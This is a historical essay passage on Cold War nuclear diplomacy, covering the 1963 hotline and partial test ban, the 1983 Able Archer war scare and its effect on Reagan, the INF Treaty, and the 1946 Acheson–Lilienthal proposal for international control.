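Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to warn that the Soviet Union would take any action necessary, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson made no threat in reply, but according to his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, he ordered the American fleet towards the Syrian coast. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the danger passed once Israel, which had already accepted a ceasefire, stopped fighting. Soviet officials had also told a KGB officer to find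 out informally, over lunch with an American official, how Washington would respond to a Soviet intervention, but the lunch took place too late to matter. If the morning's exchange had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have acted without information they could have collected in a slower crisis.

The hotline largely solved the problem of slow messages that Kennedy and Khrushchev had faced, but a leader could use it to threaten as easily as to explain. Simon and Simon (2020) point out in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that by the late 1960s the two governments' ordinary communications were at least as fast. They argue that leaders kept using the line because a private message on it had come to signal a wish to act, for the length of the crisis, as if they trusted each other. They tested this on the wars of 1967 and 1973, both of which the superpowers managed successfully, so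 it remains unclear how reliable the signal would be when a leader wanted to deceive.

### Five years of argument over testing

Talks on a nuclear test ban had a longer and more difficult history. In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether a country could test in secret. Explosions in the air would be fairly hard to hide, because aircraft could collect radioactive debris and instruments could record the blast from far away. Underground explosions were harder to identify because their tremors resembled those of earthquakes. The experts proposed a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and ten on ships, which they thought could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. If the cause of a tremor remained in doubt, inspectors would visit the site.

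The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty that October and suspended their tests. Within months, American scientists concluded from new data on their own underground explosions that the network would leave many more tremors unexplained than the experts had thought. The number of inspections then became the main obstacle. American officials wanted enough to deter cheating, while Soviet officials suspected that inspectors would be spies. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

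The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. In an invented example, instruments record 100 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 14% chance of catching at least one test, four would have a 19% chance, eight 35% and twenty 68%. The demand for twenty inspections was therefore clearly different from the offer of three, even though real inspectors would do better than these figures by choosing the most suspicious sites.

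The positions moved as follows:

| Date | Western demand, inspections a year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 12–20 | 3 |
| April 1962 | International verification of some kind | No international verification |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| Early 1963 | At least 7 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (reported offer of 30 over seven years) | 2–3, with a hint of withdrawal |
| August 1963 | None | None |

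Shortly before the Cuban crisis, both governments were interested in a technical solution. Scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings between Eastern and Western researchers, had suggested unstaffed automatic seismic stations. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the idea worth developing but wrote that it would take many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned and would still require "a modest number of on-site inspections".

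Khrushchev accepted a few inspections in his letter of 19 December 1962. He wrote that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to Realtime1960s, a site that retells the decade's news. His acceptance may not have been a result of the crisis, because the Soviet Union had offered about the same number before and then withdrawn the offer. In his reply, Kennedy described two or three inspections as a figure that Moscow had indicated "some time ago".

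The exchange then ran into a dispute that no hotline could have prevented. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean told Kennedy he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev felt the Americans had tricked him into a concession. In late April 1963, six months after both leaders had feared a nuclear war, the two sides were still one or two inspections a year apart. Western diplomats had reportedly proposed an average of just over four, while Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw his offer of even two or three, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

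### How the treaty avoided the dispute

In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Americans and the British offered a draft treaty banning all nuclear tests and another that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. In September, Khrushchev (1962) declared himself ready to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but he wanted underground tests to stop while negotiations continued. Allowing them to go on would create "a kind of illusion", he wrote, because the public would think the arms race was ending while governments went on improving their weapons. The Americans refused to accept a promise to stop underground tests without inspections.

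On 10 June 1963 Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and described the two countries' shared interest in avoiding war. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow, and that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and no longer asked for a halt to underground tests.

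The Moscow talks opened on 15 July, and the negotiators finished in ten days. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests whose radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country's borders. Each government would watch for violations with its own instruments, and any party could withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

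Khrushchev had accepted the kind of treaty he had called an illusion less than a year before. He had been right about its effect on the arms race, as the nuclear powers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and nearly all the later ones were underground.

### Why 1963?

The case that the missile crisis was the cause begins with the priorities the leaders stated. In his broadcast of 27 October 1962, during the confrontation, Khrushchev proposed signing a test ban. The next day, according to the State Department, he told Kennedy that he wanted to continue exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons. Kennedy listed the "great effort for a nuclear test ban" among the matters that deserved priority. At the end of the year, Khrushchev and Brezhnev wrote in *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962) that a sensible approach on both sides had averted disaster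 and that the world now expected energetic efforts to prevent new crises.

But a leader who feared nuclear war had no obvious reason to choose a treaty that left the weapons and most of their development alone. Public fear of fallout explains the treaty's contents better. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium from tests in milk and in children's teeth. A ban on explosions in the open air dealt with this problem. Fallout explains the timing less well. Public alarm had already helped bring about the suspension of tests in 1958, but had not by itself produced a treaty. But governments carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year, so the pressure was probably still growing when the negotiators met. Both superpowers had also finished large series of atmospheric tests by the end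 of 1962 and had less to lose by stopping.

The best alternative explanation for Khrushchev's change of position in the summer of 1963 is the Soviet quarrel with China. Mao Zedong's government had accused him of recklessness for putting missiles in Cuba and of cowardice for removing them. Chinese and Soviet delegations met in Moscow from 5 to 20 July but failed to settle their differences. The American and British negotiators arrived during these talks, and the test ban treaty was ready five days after they ended. China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, and a ban that most countries supported would isolate it. Kennedy also hoped to slow the Chinese programme, and told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev about this.

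The Soviet dispute with China explains the timing of the test ban better than the missile crisis does, since the inspection talks stalled for half a year after the crisis. But the two causes overlap, because the outcome in Cuba had made the dispute worse. Part of the crisis's effect on the test ban may therefore have come through Khrushchev's break with Mao rather than through fear of war.

Better monitoring could also explain why governments accepted a treaty without inspectors, but it cannot explain why they waited until 1963, because the technology made a limited ban possible well before then. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space since 1960, but it launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions on 17 October 1963, a week after the treaty came into force. To detect tests in the air, it relied mainly on older methods. American planes had collected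 debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, and another plane was on such a mission on 27 October 1962 when its pilot made a navigational error and strayed over the Soviet far east.

The evidence that the crisis led to the test ban is thus weaker than the evidence that it led to the hotline. Before October 1962, the two sides disagreed about a limited treaty only over whether to halt underground tests as well, and their dispute over a complete ban continued much as before after the crisis. Fear of war probably made both leaders readier to settle for a partial agreement, and Kennedy, who had come out of the crisis well, had more freedom to propose one to the American public. Even so, a similar treaty could easily have followed a year or two later without Cuba. The hotline might also have come about without Cuba, but both governments had formally proposed better communications in 1962 without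 reaching an agreement, even though both leaders had liked the idea since 1960.

### A lesson in missiles

The crisis also persuaded some Soviet officials that they needed more weapons. Dobrynin recalled that the leadership saw the outcome as close to a humiliation. Kuznetsov, the diplomat who had discussed inspections with Dean, reportedly told the American negotiator John McCloy soon after the crisis that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. In 1962 the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States. By 1970 it had well over a thousand, more than the United States had.

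The humiliation came partly from how Kennedy had settled the crisis. Because the Soviet government had to keep quiet about the deal over the missiles in Turkey, Khrushchev seemed to have retreated in return for nothing but a promise about Cuba. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted in January 1989 that he had cut an explicit reference to the deal from Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. For a quarter of a century, many Americans could believe that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down, and Soviet officials had reason to conclude that they had lost because they had too few missiles.

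The Cuban crisis only partly explains the Soviet build-up. Before 1962, Soviet leaders already wanted to catch up with the United States, and engineers were designing some of the new missiles. But the humiliation gave those who wanted a larger arsenal a strong argument, and they kept using it after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964.

The fear of 1962 could still have been real, because a government can fear an accidental war and also believe that more missiles will make it safer or help it bargain. In terms of the earlier payoff example, the crisis made both sides more willing to cooperate on communications and limit open-air tests, where racing brought little advantage, but had much less effect on their willingness to limit their arsenals. Later crises therefore need a separate test for each kind of restraint, since rivals may improve their communications and expand their forces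 in the same decade.

### Dangers the leaders did not see

On 27 October, the day of Khrushchev's broadcast, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the quarantine line and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Its crew had been out of touch with Moscow, the air was hot and foul, and the batteries were running down. The Americans didn't know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

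Witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing, and some doubt that he gave the order at all. The episode became widely known only in 2002, when veterans of the crisis met in Havana for its fortieth anniversary. Other dangers became known almost as slowly. American intelligence had estimated about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were more than 40,000, and it had not established that they had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Soviet units had moved nuclear cruise missiles within range of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. McNamara did not learn the number and purpose of these weapons until 1992.

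Kennedy therefore cannot have proposed a hotline or a test ban because of B-59, and there is no sign that Khrushchev accepted either for that reason. Their fear came from the warnings of nuclear war they had sent each other and from the few accidents they both knew about. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down an American reconnaissance plane on 27 October without permission from Moscow. Khrushchev also complained to Kennedy that another American plane had strayed over the Soviet far east, where his forces could have mistaken it for a bomber. Kennedy apologised and promised precautions. These incidents were alarming partly because each leader could see that the other did not fully control his own forces.

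How much a near miss affected policy thus depended much more on whether the leaders knew about it than on how dangerous it was. The agreements of 1963 were limited in the same way. Kennedy and Khrushchev had experienced slow messages between their capitals, so they fixed that problem. B-59's officers had a different communications problem. The Pentagon had sent Moscow a description of the signals its ships would use to bring submarines to the surface, but the officers later said that it had never reached them. A faster line between the Pentagon and Moscow would not have told them that the explosions were those signals.

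## Whether the 1983 war scare was real and changed policy

As with the submarine B-59 in 1962, American leaders learned only later how Soviet forces had reacted to a NATO exercise in November 1983. Some Soviet officials may have feared that the exercise was cover for a nuclear attack, but historians disagree about how many believed this and how firmly. President Reagan could have changed American policy because he believed the Soviets were afraid, even if he was wrong.

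### From the KGB's watch to Able Archer

Relations between the superpowers had been getting worse since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Reagan took office in 1981 and began a large military build-up. NATO was preparing to station new American missiles in Western Europe at the end of 1983, in response to the Soviet SS-20s already aimed at the region. Soviet experts worried that one of the new missiles, the Pershing II, could strike within five or six minutes of launch. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme to develop missile defences. Soviet leaders imagined a war in which accurate American missiles destroyed most of their arsenal and the new defences stopped whatever was left.

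The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had been working since about 1981 on a project to detect preparations for a surprise attack. It was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles lists some of the signs the KGB wanted its officers to look for, including unusually full car parks, blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock.

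In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its officers in NATO capitals to report every two weeks on signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, even when they had nothing new. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, many officers in London didn't believe in the threat but sent what headquarters wanted. They once forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. The reports thus added to the fears that had led Moscow to demand them.

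On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. The head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told Erich Mielke, who ran East Germany's security service, the Stasi, that everything had pointed to a spy plane. Reagan harshly condemned the attack. Later that month the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, wrote in the newspaper Pravda that events had dispelled any illusion that the Reagan administration's policy might improve.

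Stanislav Petrov's false alarm came on 26 September, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner. The satellite warning system was only about a year old, and it gave the Soviet Union at most 25 minutes' notice of an attack. Petrov reported the alarm as false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement straight away.

Able Archer ended a long series of NATO exercises in November. In its scenario, Soviet forces had crossed into West Germany on 4 November, using chemical weapons. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staff practised responding with nuclear weapons, first against cities in Eastern Europe and then in an all-out attack on the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. NATO ran the exercise every year, but in 1983 it tested new procedures for releasing the weapons and moved its forces, on paper, through every stage of alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified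 and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some aircrews taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Earlier in the series, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in previous years. According to documents in a State Department history, fighter-bomber units in East Germany went on heightened alert on 2 November, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft stood ready to attack at 30 minutes' notice. The Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland also went on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

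### The evidence for a real scare

Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, read about the East German alert on 5 November. His commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots advised him to wait and watch, and the Soviet units stood down some days later.

Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, credits Perroots with preventing a deadly escalation by interpreting the Soviet moves correctly. Perroots gave himself less credit in a letter he sent in January 1989, as he retired from running the Defense Intelligence Agency. He had guessed that the Soviet units were reacting to the exercise, but he advised waiting because he had too little evidence to justify an American alert. A report about the nuclear preparations in Poland did not appear until December. He wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given had he known then what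 he learned later. The advisory board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and it is a good example of the luck that Pelopidas thinks people mistake for control.

Perroots's letter led the board, a panel of outsiders who advised the president on intelligence, to spend a year on the subject. Its staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. They finished their report in February 1990, but the public could not read it until October 2015, after a twelve-year effort by the National Security Archive, a private research organisation in Washington.

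The advisory board concluded that American actions in 1983 might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, many more than in earlier years. Units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the forces that would use them, and suspended almost all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. But the board found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge", and acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

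Much of what the West knew about the KGB's part in this came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He supplied the RYAN instructions and described an urgent telegram, sent on 8 or 9 November, about an alert at American bases. Security at those bases had tightened because of a bombing in Beirut that killed 241 American servicemen in October. Perroots pointed out that Gordievsky knew nothing about the Soviet air force's alert. The evidence about the air force therefore reached the West separately from the evidence about the KGB, and critics cannot dismiss both by discrediting Gordievsky. But Gordievsky told his debriefers that he had never believed in the threat, and that the RYAN scare might have been a ploy in Moscow's internal politics.

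Soviet sources offer less support. The National Security Archive (2025) has published a confidential article from a February 1984 Soviet military journal, in which a colonel wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell apart from real preparations for large-scale aggression. The article was written for military readers, so it was not meant to sway Western voters. Still, an officer could find an exercise disturbingly realistic while knowing that it was an exercise.

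### The case from Warsaw Pact archives

Miles went through records in Berlin, Prague, Moscow and elsewhere, and found no sign that Soviet or allied leaders thought Able Archer might conceal an attack. The East German military set out much of the script in a report beforehand and explained that the nuclear part served the purposes of the exercise. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signals on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported that NATO was not preparing for war.

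RYAN looks much less formidable in these records than in Gordievsky's account. It was a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. In 1983 the services involved were still arguing about which signs to include, and they didn't settle on a list of 292 until 1986. A month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the central decisions about the project had yet to be made. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, considered it a waste of time. Leaders probably would not have started a nuclear war because of results from a system that its own builders did not trust.

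The Politburo, the committee of top Soviet leaders, had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the scare, has suggested that the important conversations could have happened at the bedside of Andropov, the Soviet leader, who was seriously ill. Miles replies that Andropov's security staff recalled no emergency visits. Several of the officials Andropov would have summoned, or their close colleagues, later denied that anyone had expected an attack. One was Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, who accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to improve his standing in the West.

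The date the Soviet alert ended could settle much of the argument, but the accounts differ. Miles says it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when commanders who feared a disguised attack would have had most reason to stay on guard. According to the advisory board's evidence, it lasted until about 11 November, when the exercise was ending, as one would expect if the exercise had frightened the commanders.

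Petrov's alarm also bears on whether the war scare was real. Miles argues that if the General Staff had really expected an American attack, it would have questioned Petrov's judgement instead of accepting it at once. But Petrov's screens showed only five missiles, and a surprise attack meant to disarm the Soviet Union would have used hundreds, so an officer could have feared such an attack and still thought this alarm looked wrong. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, agrees with Miles about Able Archer and suggests that the September alarm may reveal more than the exercise about how stable the nuclear standoff was. Unlike a routine exercise, a warning of incoming missiles required someone to decide whether to fire.

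American intelligence analysts had reached a similar conclusion to Miles's by May 1984. They told the government that Soviet leaders did not see a danger of imminent conflict, and that Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had expected NATO to attack. They treated most Soviet talk of war as propaganda against the new missiles in Europe. The Defense Intelligence Agency later put more weight on the instability of the Soviet leadership. Andropov needed the support of the armed forces when he came to power, and a foreign threat was a good argument for funding them.

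### What the records can support

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they often address different claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders feared that the United States was gaining military superiority | KGB reports, leaders' private remarks and American intelligence | Well established |
| Soviet air units prepared nuclear weapons during Able Archer | American signals intelligence | Well established, but the motive is not |
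| Some officers or officials feared that the exercise might hide an attack | Gordievsky's account, and secret preparations on the ground | Plausible |
| The top leadership expected an attack that November | Later interpretation only; Politburo records and most witnesses point the other way | Unlikely |
| The Soviet Union was about to strike first | None that is direct | Unsupported |

Miles's archives are strongest on what leaders discussed and what their allies' intelligence services told them. They contain less about local commanders in Poland, whose orders are mostly in Russian military archives that remain closed. The surviving documents are also a biased sample, because the Stasi shredded many files in late 1989 but spared those that made its officers look competent or peace-loving. Western intelligence is weaker on leaders' thinking, since an intercepted order can show that crews loaded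 bombs but not what anyone in Moscow believed.

The State Department's historians wrote in 2021 that the reason for the Soviet reaction "remains unclear". After a court upheld the CIA's refusal to release an original copy of Perroots's letter, the department quietly removed the 15-page appendix containing that judgement, along with the letter, from the official edition. The National Security Archive has put the missing pages back online.

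The exercise could also have been dangerous even if no Soviet leader expected an attack. If Perroots had recommended a precautionary alert, Soviet pilots sitting in armed aircraft would have seen American crews arming theirs, and each side's caution would have looked to the other like preparation for an attack. Perroots asked in his letter what might have happened then, and that question can't be answered from the Politburo's silence or the reports from Prague.

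### How much fear is enough to act on

The US government did not have to be sure that the Soviet fear was real before responding to it. The advisory board criticised the 1984 analysts mainly for offering a single confident conclusion. It thought they should have set out several explanations for Soviet behaviour, and estimated how likely each was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it.

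Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst sees only a 20% chance that the Soviet fear is genuine. Ignoring a genuine fear would do the United States 100 units of harm by adding to the danger of war, while reassuring a government that was only pretending would do 5, through lost bargaining strength and embarrassment. The expected harm is then 20 from ignoring the fear (0.2 × 100) and 4 from offering reassurance (0.8 × 5). With these harm figures, reassurance is the better choice whenever the chance of genuine fear is above about 5%.

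The analysts could have been right that Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still have given the president poor guidance. But this is true only if the United States could reassure Moscow without giving up much. If reassurance had meant cancelling the new missiles in Europe, as Moscow wanted, being fooled would have done much more harm, and American officials had good reason to suspect that the talk of war was meant to get those missiles cancelled.

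William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a more alarming assessment in June 1984. Some of the Soviet measures since the early 1980s had been expensive. In the spring of 1984, for instance, the army had withheld its trucks from the harvest for the first time since the run-up to the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Casey argued that the expense made the Soviet expressions of concern more believable. The concessions of 1962 had likewise been better evidence of fear than the letters. Reagan called the events "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, was less convinced, and wondered why Moscow hadn't raised its fears through diplomats if they were real.

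### Reagan's change of tone

Reagan had already changed how he spoke about the Soviet Union before he read Casey's memorandum. In March 1983 he had called it an "evil empire". In a televised address on 16 January 1984, he said that the two countries' common interests included avoiding war and reducing arms, and that disliking each other's systems was no reason to refuse to talk. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding that they had much in common.

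The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* describes the war scare as an epiphany for Reagan, and Kaplan doubts that the Cold War would have ended as it did without the scare. Reagan's own words give this some support. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had just been discussing a small group of experts who might help open channels to Moscow. In his memoirs he recalled learning that many Soviet officials thought the Americans might launch a nuclear first strike.

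But neither passage mentions Able Archer, and Reagan may not have heard of it. Kaplan writes that McFarlane showed Reagan Gordievsky's reports within days of the exercise. But McFarlane told the advisory board that he could not remember hearing about Able Archer while he worked at the White House, and none of the president's daily intelligence briefings from the time mentioned it. The British did not press their concerns in Washington until the following March, two months after the speech. Reports that the Soviets were generally afraid had been arriving all year, so Reagan could have known that by November, but he is unlikely to have known that Soviet crews had been loading nuclear bombs.

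McFarlane's accounts conflict. Kaplan quotes him recalling that Reagan read the reports with "genuine anxiety". But in a CIA memorandum of December 1988, printed by the State Department's historians, McFarlane said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways Americans could not let bother them or faking fear to gain an advantage. He also said the January speech was a step in a long-planned shift from building up strength to diplomacy. The National Security Archive points out that this later account is hard to reconcile with Reagan's diary from the time, in which he wanted to reassure the Soviets. McFarlane may also have preferred, looking back, to describe the policy as planned.

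Other things had frightened Reagan before Able Archer began. On 10 October he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy the area around Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote that it left him "greatly depressed", and he resolved to keep a strong deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. That autumn his defence secretary and his top general briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. He called the briefing a most sobering experience and later wrote that the sequence of events in it had resembled the film. Scientists had meanwhile begun to warn that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", one of several ideas that made nuclear war seem less survivable to leaders.

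Reagan wanted to talk to the Soviets before the 1983 war scare. In April 1981, while recovering from an assassination attempt, he wrote by hand to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in the hope of better relations. A year later he said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He also met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately at the White House on 15 February 1983. The Foreign Policy Research Institute presents that meeting as a response to British intelligence about RYAN, but the KGB directive that alarmed Gordievsky is dated 17 February, two days after the meeting.

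Reagan also had practical reasons to adopt a new tone in January 1984. The first American missiles had arrived in Europe, so he could negotiate without seeming to give in to Soviet pressure, and he faced an election in November. Jack Matlock, his adviser on the Soviet Union, wrote in January that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate war and worried more about falling behind over the next five to ten years.

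Alarm most likely gave urgency to something Reagan had already wanted to do. The alarm seems to have come from the film, the briefing and a general awareness of Soviet fear, with Able Archer itself contributing little or nothing before the speech. Torigian goes somewhat further, arguing that Reagan's mistaken belief in a Soviet war scare helped lead him towards a more stable relationship with the Soviet Union. He compares this with Khrushchev's false belief that Soviet nuclear threats had settled the Suez crisis of 1956. Leaders learn from what they think happened, so the fear that Able Archer came to represent could have affected policy even if the exercise was harmless.

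### From the hotline upgrade to the INF Treaty

In July 1984, six months after the speech, the two governments agreed to add facsimile machines to the hotline so that leaders could exchange maps and drawings as well as text. The idea and the negotiations both predated the war scare. Congress had asked the Pentagon in 1982 to study better ways of controlling nuclear crises, Reagan proposed the upgrade in May 1983, and talks began that August, before the loss of the airliner. The events of the autumn may have made both sides more eager to reach an agreement.

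The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had similar origins. Since the early 1980s, the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had been promoting permanent offices in Washington and Moscow where officials could exchange information and prevent misunderstandings. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to study the idea. Their governments signed an agreement in September 1987 and opened the centres the following year. The staff send each other routine notices, such as advance warning of missile tests, which leaves the hotline free for leaders.

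Both of these were confidence-building measures and did not limit weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing IIs that had worried Soviet planners. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow, which in 1963 had refused to accept more than three inspections a year, also let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory.

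Reagan had proposed getting rid of these missiles in November 1981, two years before Able Archer. Moscow rejected the offer, then walked out of the talks in November 1983 when the American deployment began. For more than a year after that, Reagan's softer tone achieved little. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed his January 1984 speech as propaganda, and Kremlin officials refused to receive a personal envoy he sent to Moscow with a message for Konstantin Chernenko, who had succeeded Andropov in February. That spring, Soviet forces held the most comprehensive rehearsal for nuclear war that American intelligence had ever detected, with more than 148 surface ships and 33 missile launches. If Soviet commanders had been afraid, the end of Able Archer and Reagan's speech had not calmed them.

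Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in January 1985 to start new arms talks, two months before Chernenko died and Gorbachev succeeded him. But the concessions that made the treaty possible were Gorbachev's. He accepted unequal cuts and intrusive inspections, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that the United States restrict its missile defence programme before he would sign a deal on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan's attitude had changed by early 1984, but large agreements came only after the Soviet leader changed, so most of the credit on the Soviet side belongs to Gorbachev.

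There is little sign that Able Archer influenced Gorbachev. He was in the Politburo in 1983 and later said it had never discussed the exercise. He had an ailing economy to repair and a costly war in Afghanistan to end, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 gave him a vivid sense of what radiation could do. He did tell a party congress in February 1986 that the world situation had perhaps never been as explosive since the war as in the first half of the 1980s. General tension may therefore have helped persuade him to change policy, even if the November exercise did not.

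The three agreements of 1984–87 fit the window view better than the fear view. People had proposed all of them before the autumn of 1983, and the two larger ones had to wait until both countries had leaders willing to sign them. Fear probably helped make Reagan willing, but he had shown some willingness before the scare.

### A fear that only one side could see

The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers the 1983 war scare more dangerous in some ways than the Cuban missile crisis, because only one side understood how serious it was. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew they were in a crisis, and each knew that the other knew. In 1983, Soviet commanders kept many of their preparations secret, perhaps to avoid provoking the attack they feared. American commanders saw only fragments of these preparations, and no official put them together until long after the exercise was over.

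Soviet leaders sometimes declared their fear openly. In June 1983 Andropov told Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the test ban twenty years earlier, that war might come through miscalculation, and called this danger a common foe. But Andropov's government was also campaigning to keep American missiles out of Europe, and would have said much the same things whether it was frightened or calculating. When the British ambassador raised the Soviet fears with the State Department in 1984, the department's intelligence staff prepared a sceptical briefing designed to "discourage the British", according to Jones and colleagues. Some American officials suspected that Britain just wanted Reagan to tone down his rhetoric.

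Reagan came to believe that the Soviet fear might be real, but the sense of danger was not yet shared, because Soviet leaders had no good reason to think that he was worried too. His diary was private, and they discounted his speech. In 1985, at Geneva, the leaders of both countries first jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Each then knew that the other had said it in public. No crisis had prompted the statement, and Reagan had been using its words since 1982.

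A film and a briefing affected Reagan although he was in no immediate danger at the time, so his experience does not fit Cohen's theory that leaders learn caution by expecting destruction within days. Vivid images and a detailed account of one's own war plan can apparently have some of the same effect as a crisis. But they influenced policy through Reagan's personal reaction, at a time when his intelligence agencies were telling him that the Soviet fear was mostly propaganda. Another president might have watched the same film, believed the agencies and seen no need to reassure the Soviets.

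## Agreements without a crisis and crises without an agreement

People who argue that fear brings rivals together usually cite the Cuban missile crisis, and sometimes the war scare of 1983. Agreements followed both, which is partly why people remember them. Cases fall into four groups: a crisis followed by an agreement, a crisis with no agreement, an agreement without a crisis, and neither. Cuba and 1983 both belong to the first group, and cases from that group alone can't show that a crisis makes agreement more likely. Choosing cases because they had the result one wants to explain is a form of *selection bias*. A fairer test has to include crises that produced no agreement and agreements that rivals reached without a crisis.

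### Reports, conferences and ordinary diplomacy

In 1946 the American government looked for a way to put nuclear energy under international control before any other country had the bomb. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee whose advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the laboratory that designed the bomb. The U.S. Department of State published their work as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report after Acheson and the advisers' chairman, David Lilienthal. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) notes that many such plans began from the fact that the same materials could serve a power station or a bomb. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the most dangerous parts of the industry and do its own research. According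 to Los Alamos National Laboratory, these powers were meant to give the authority enough knowledge to recognise new threats, which a body that only enforced rules would lack.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added automatic punishment for violations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one. The Soviet Union would have had to stop first and trust the Americans to disarm later. It opposed the plan in the Security Council and tested its own bomb in 1949.

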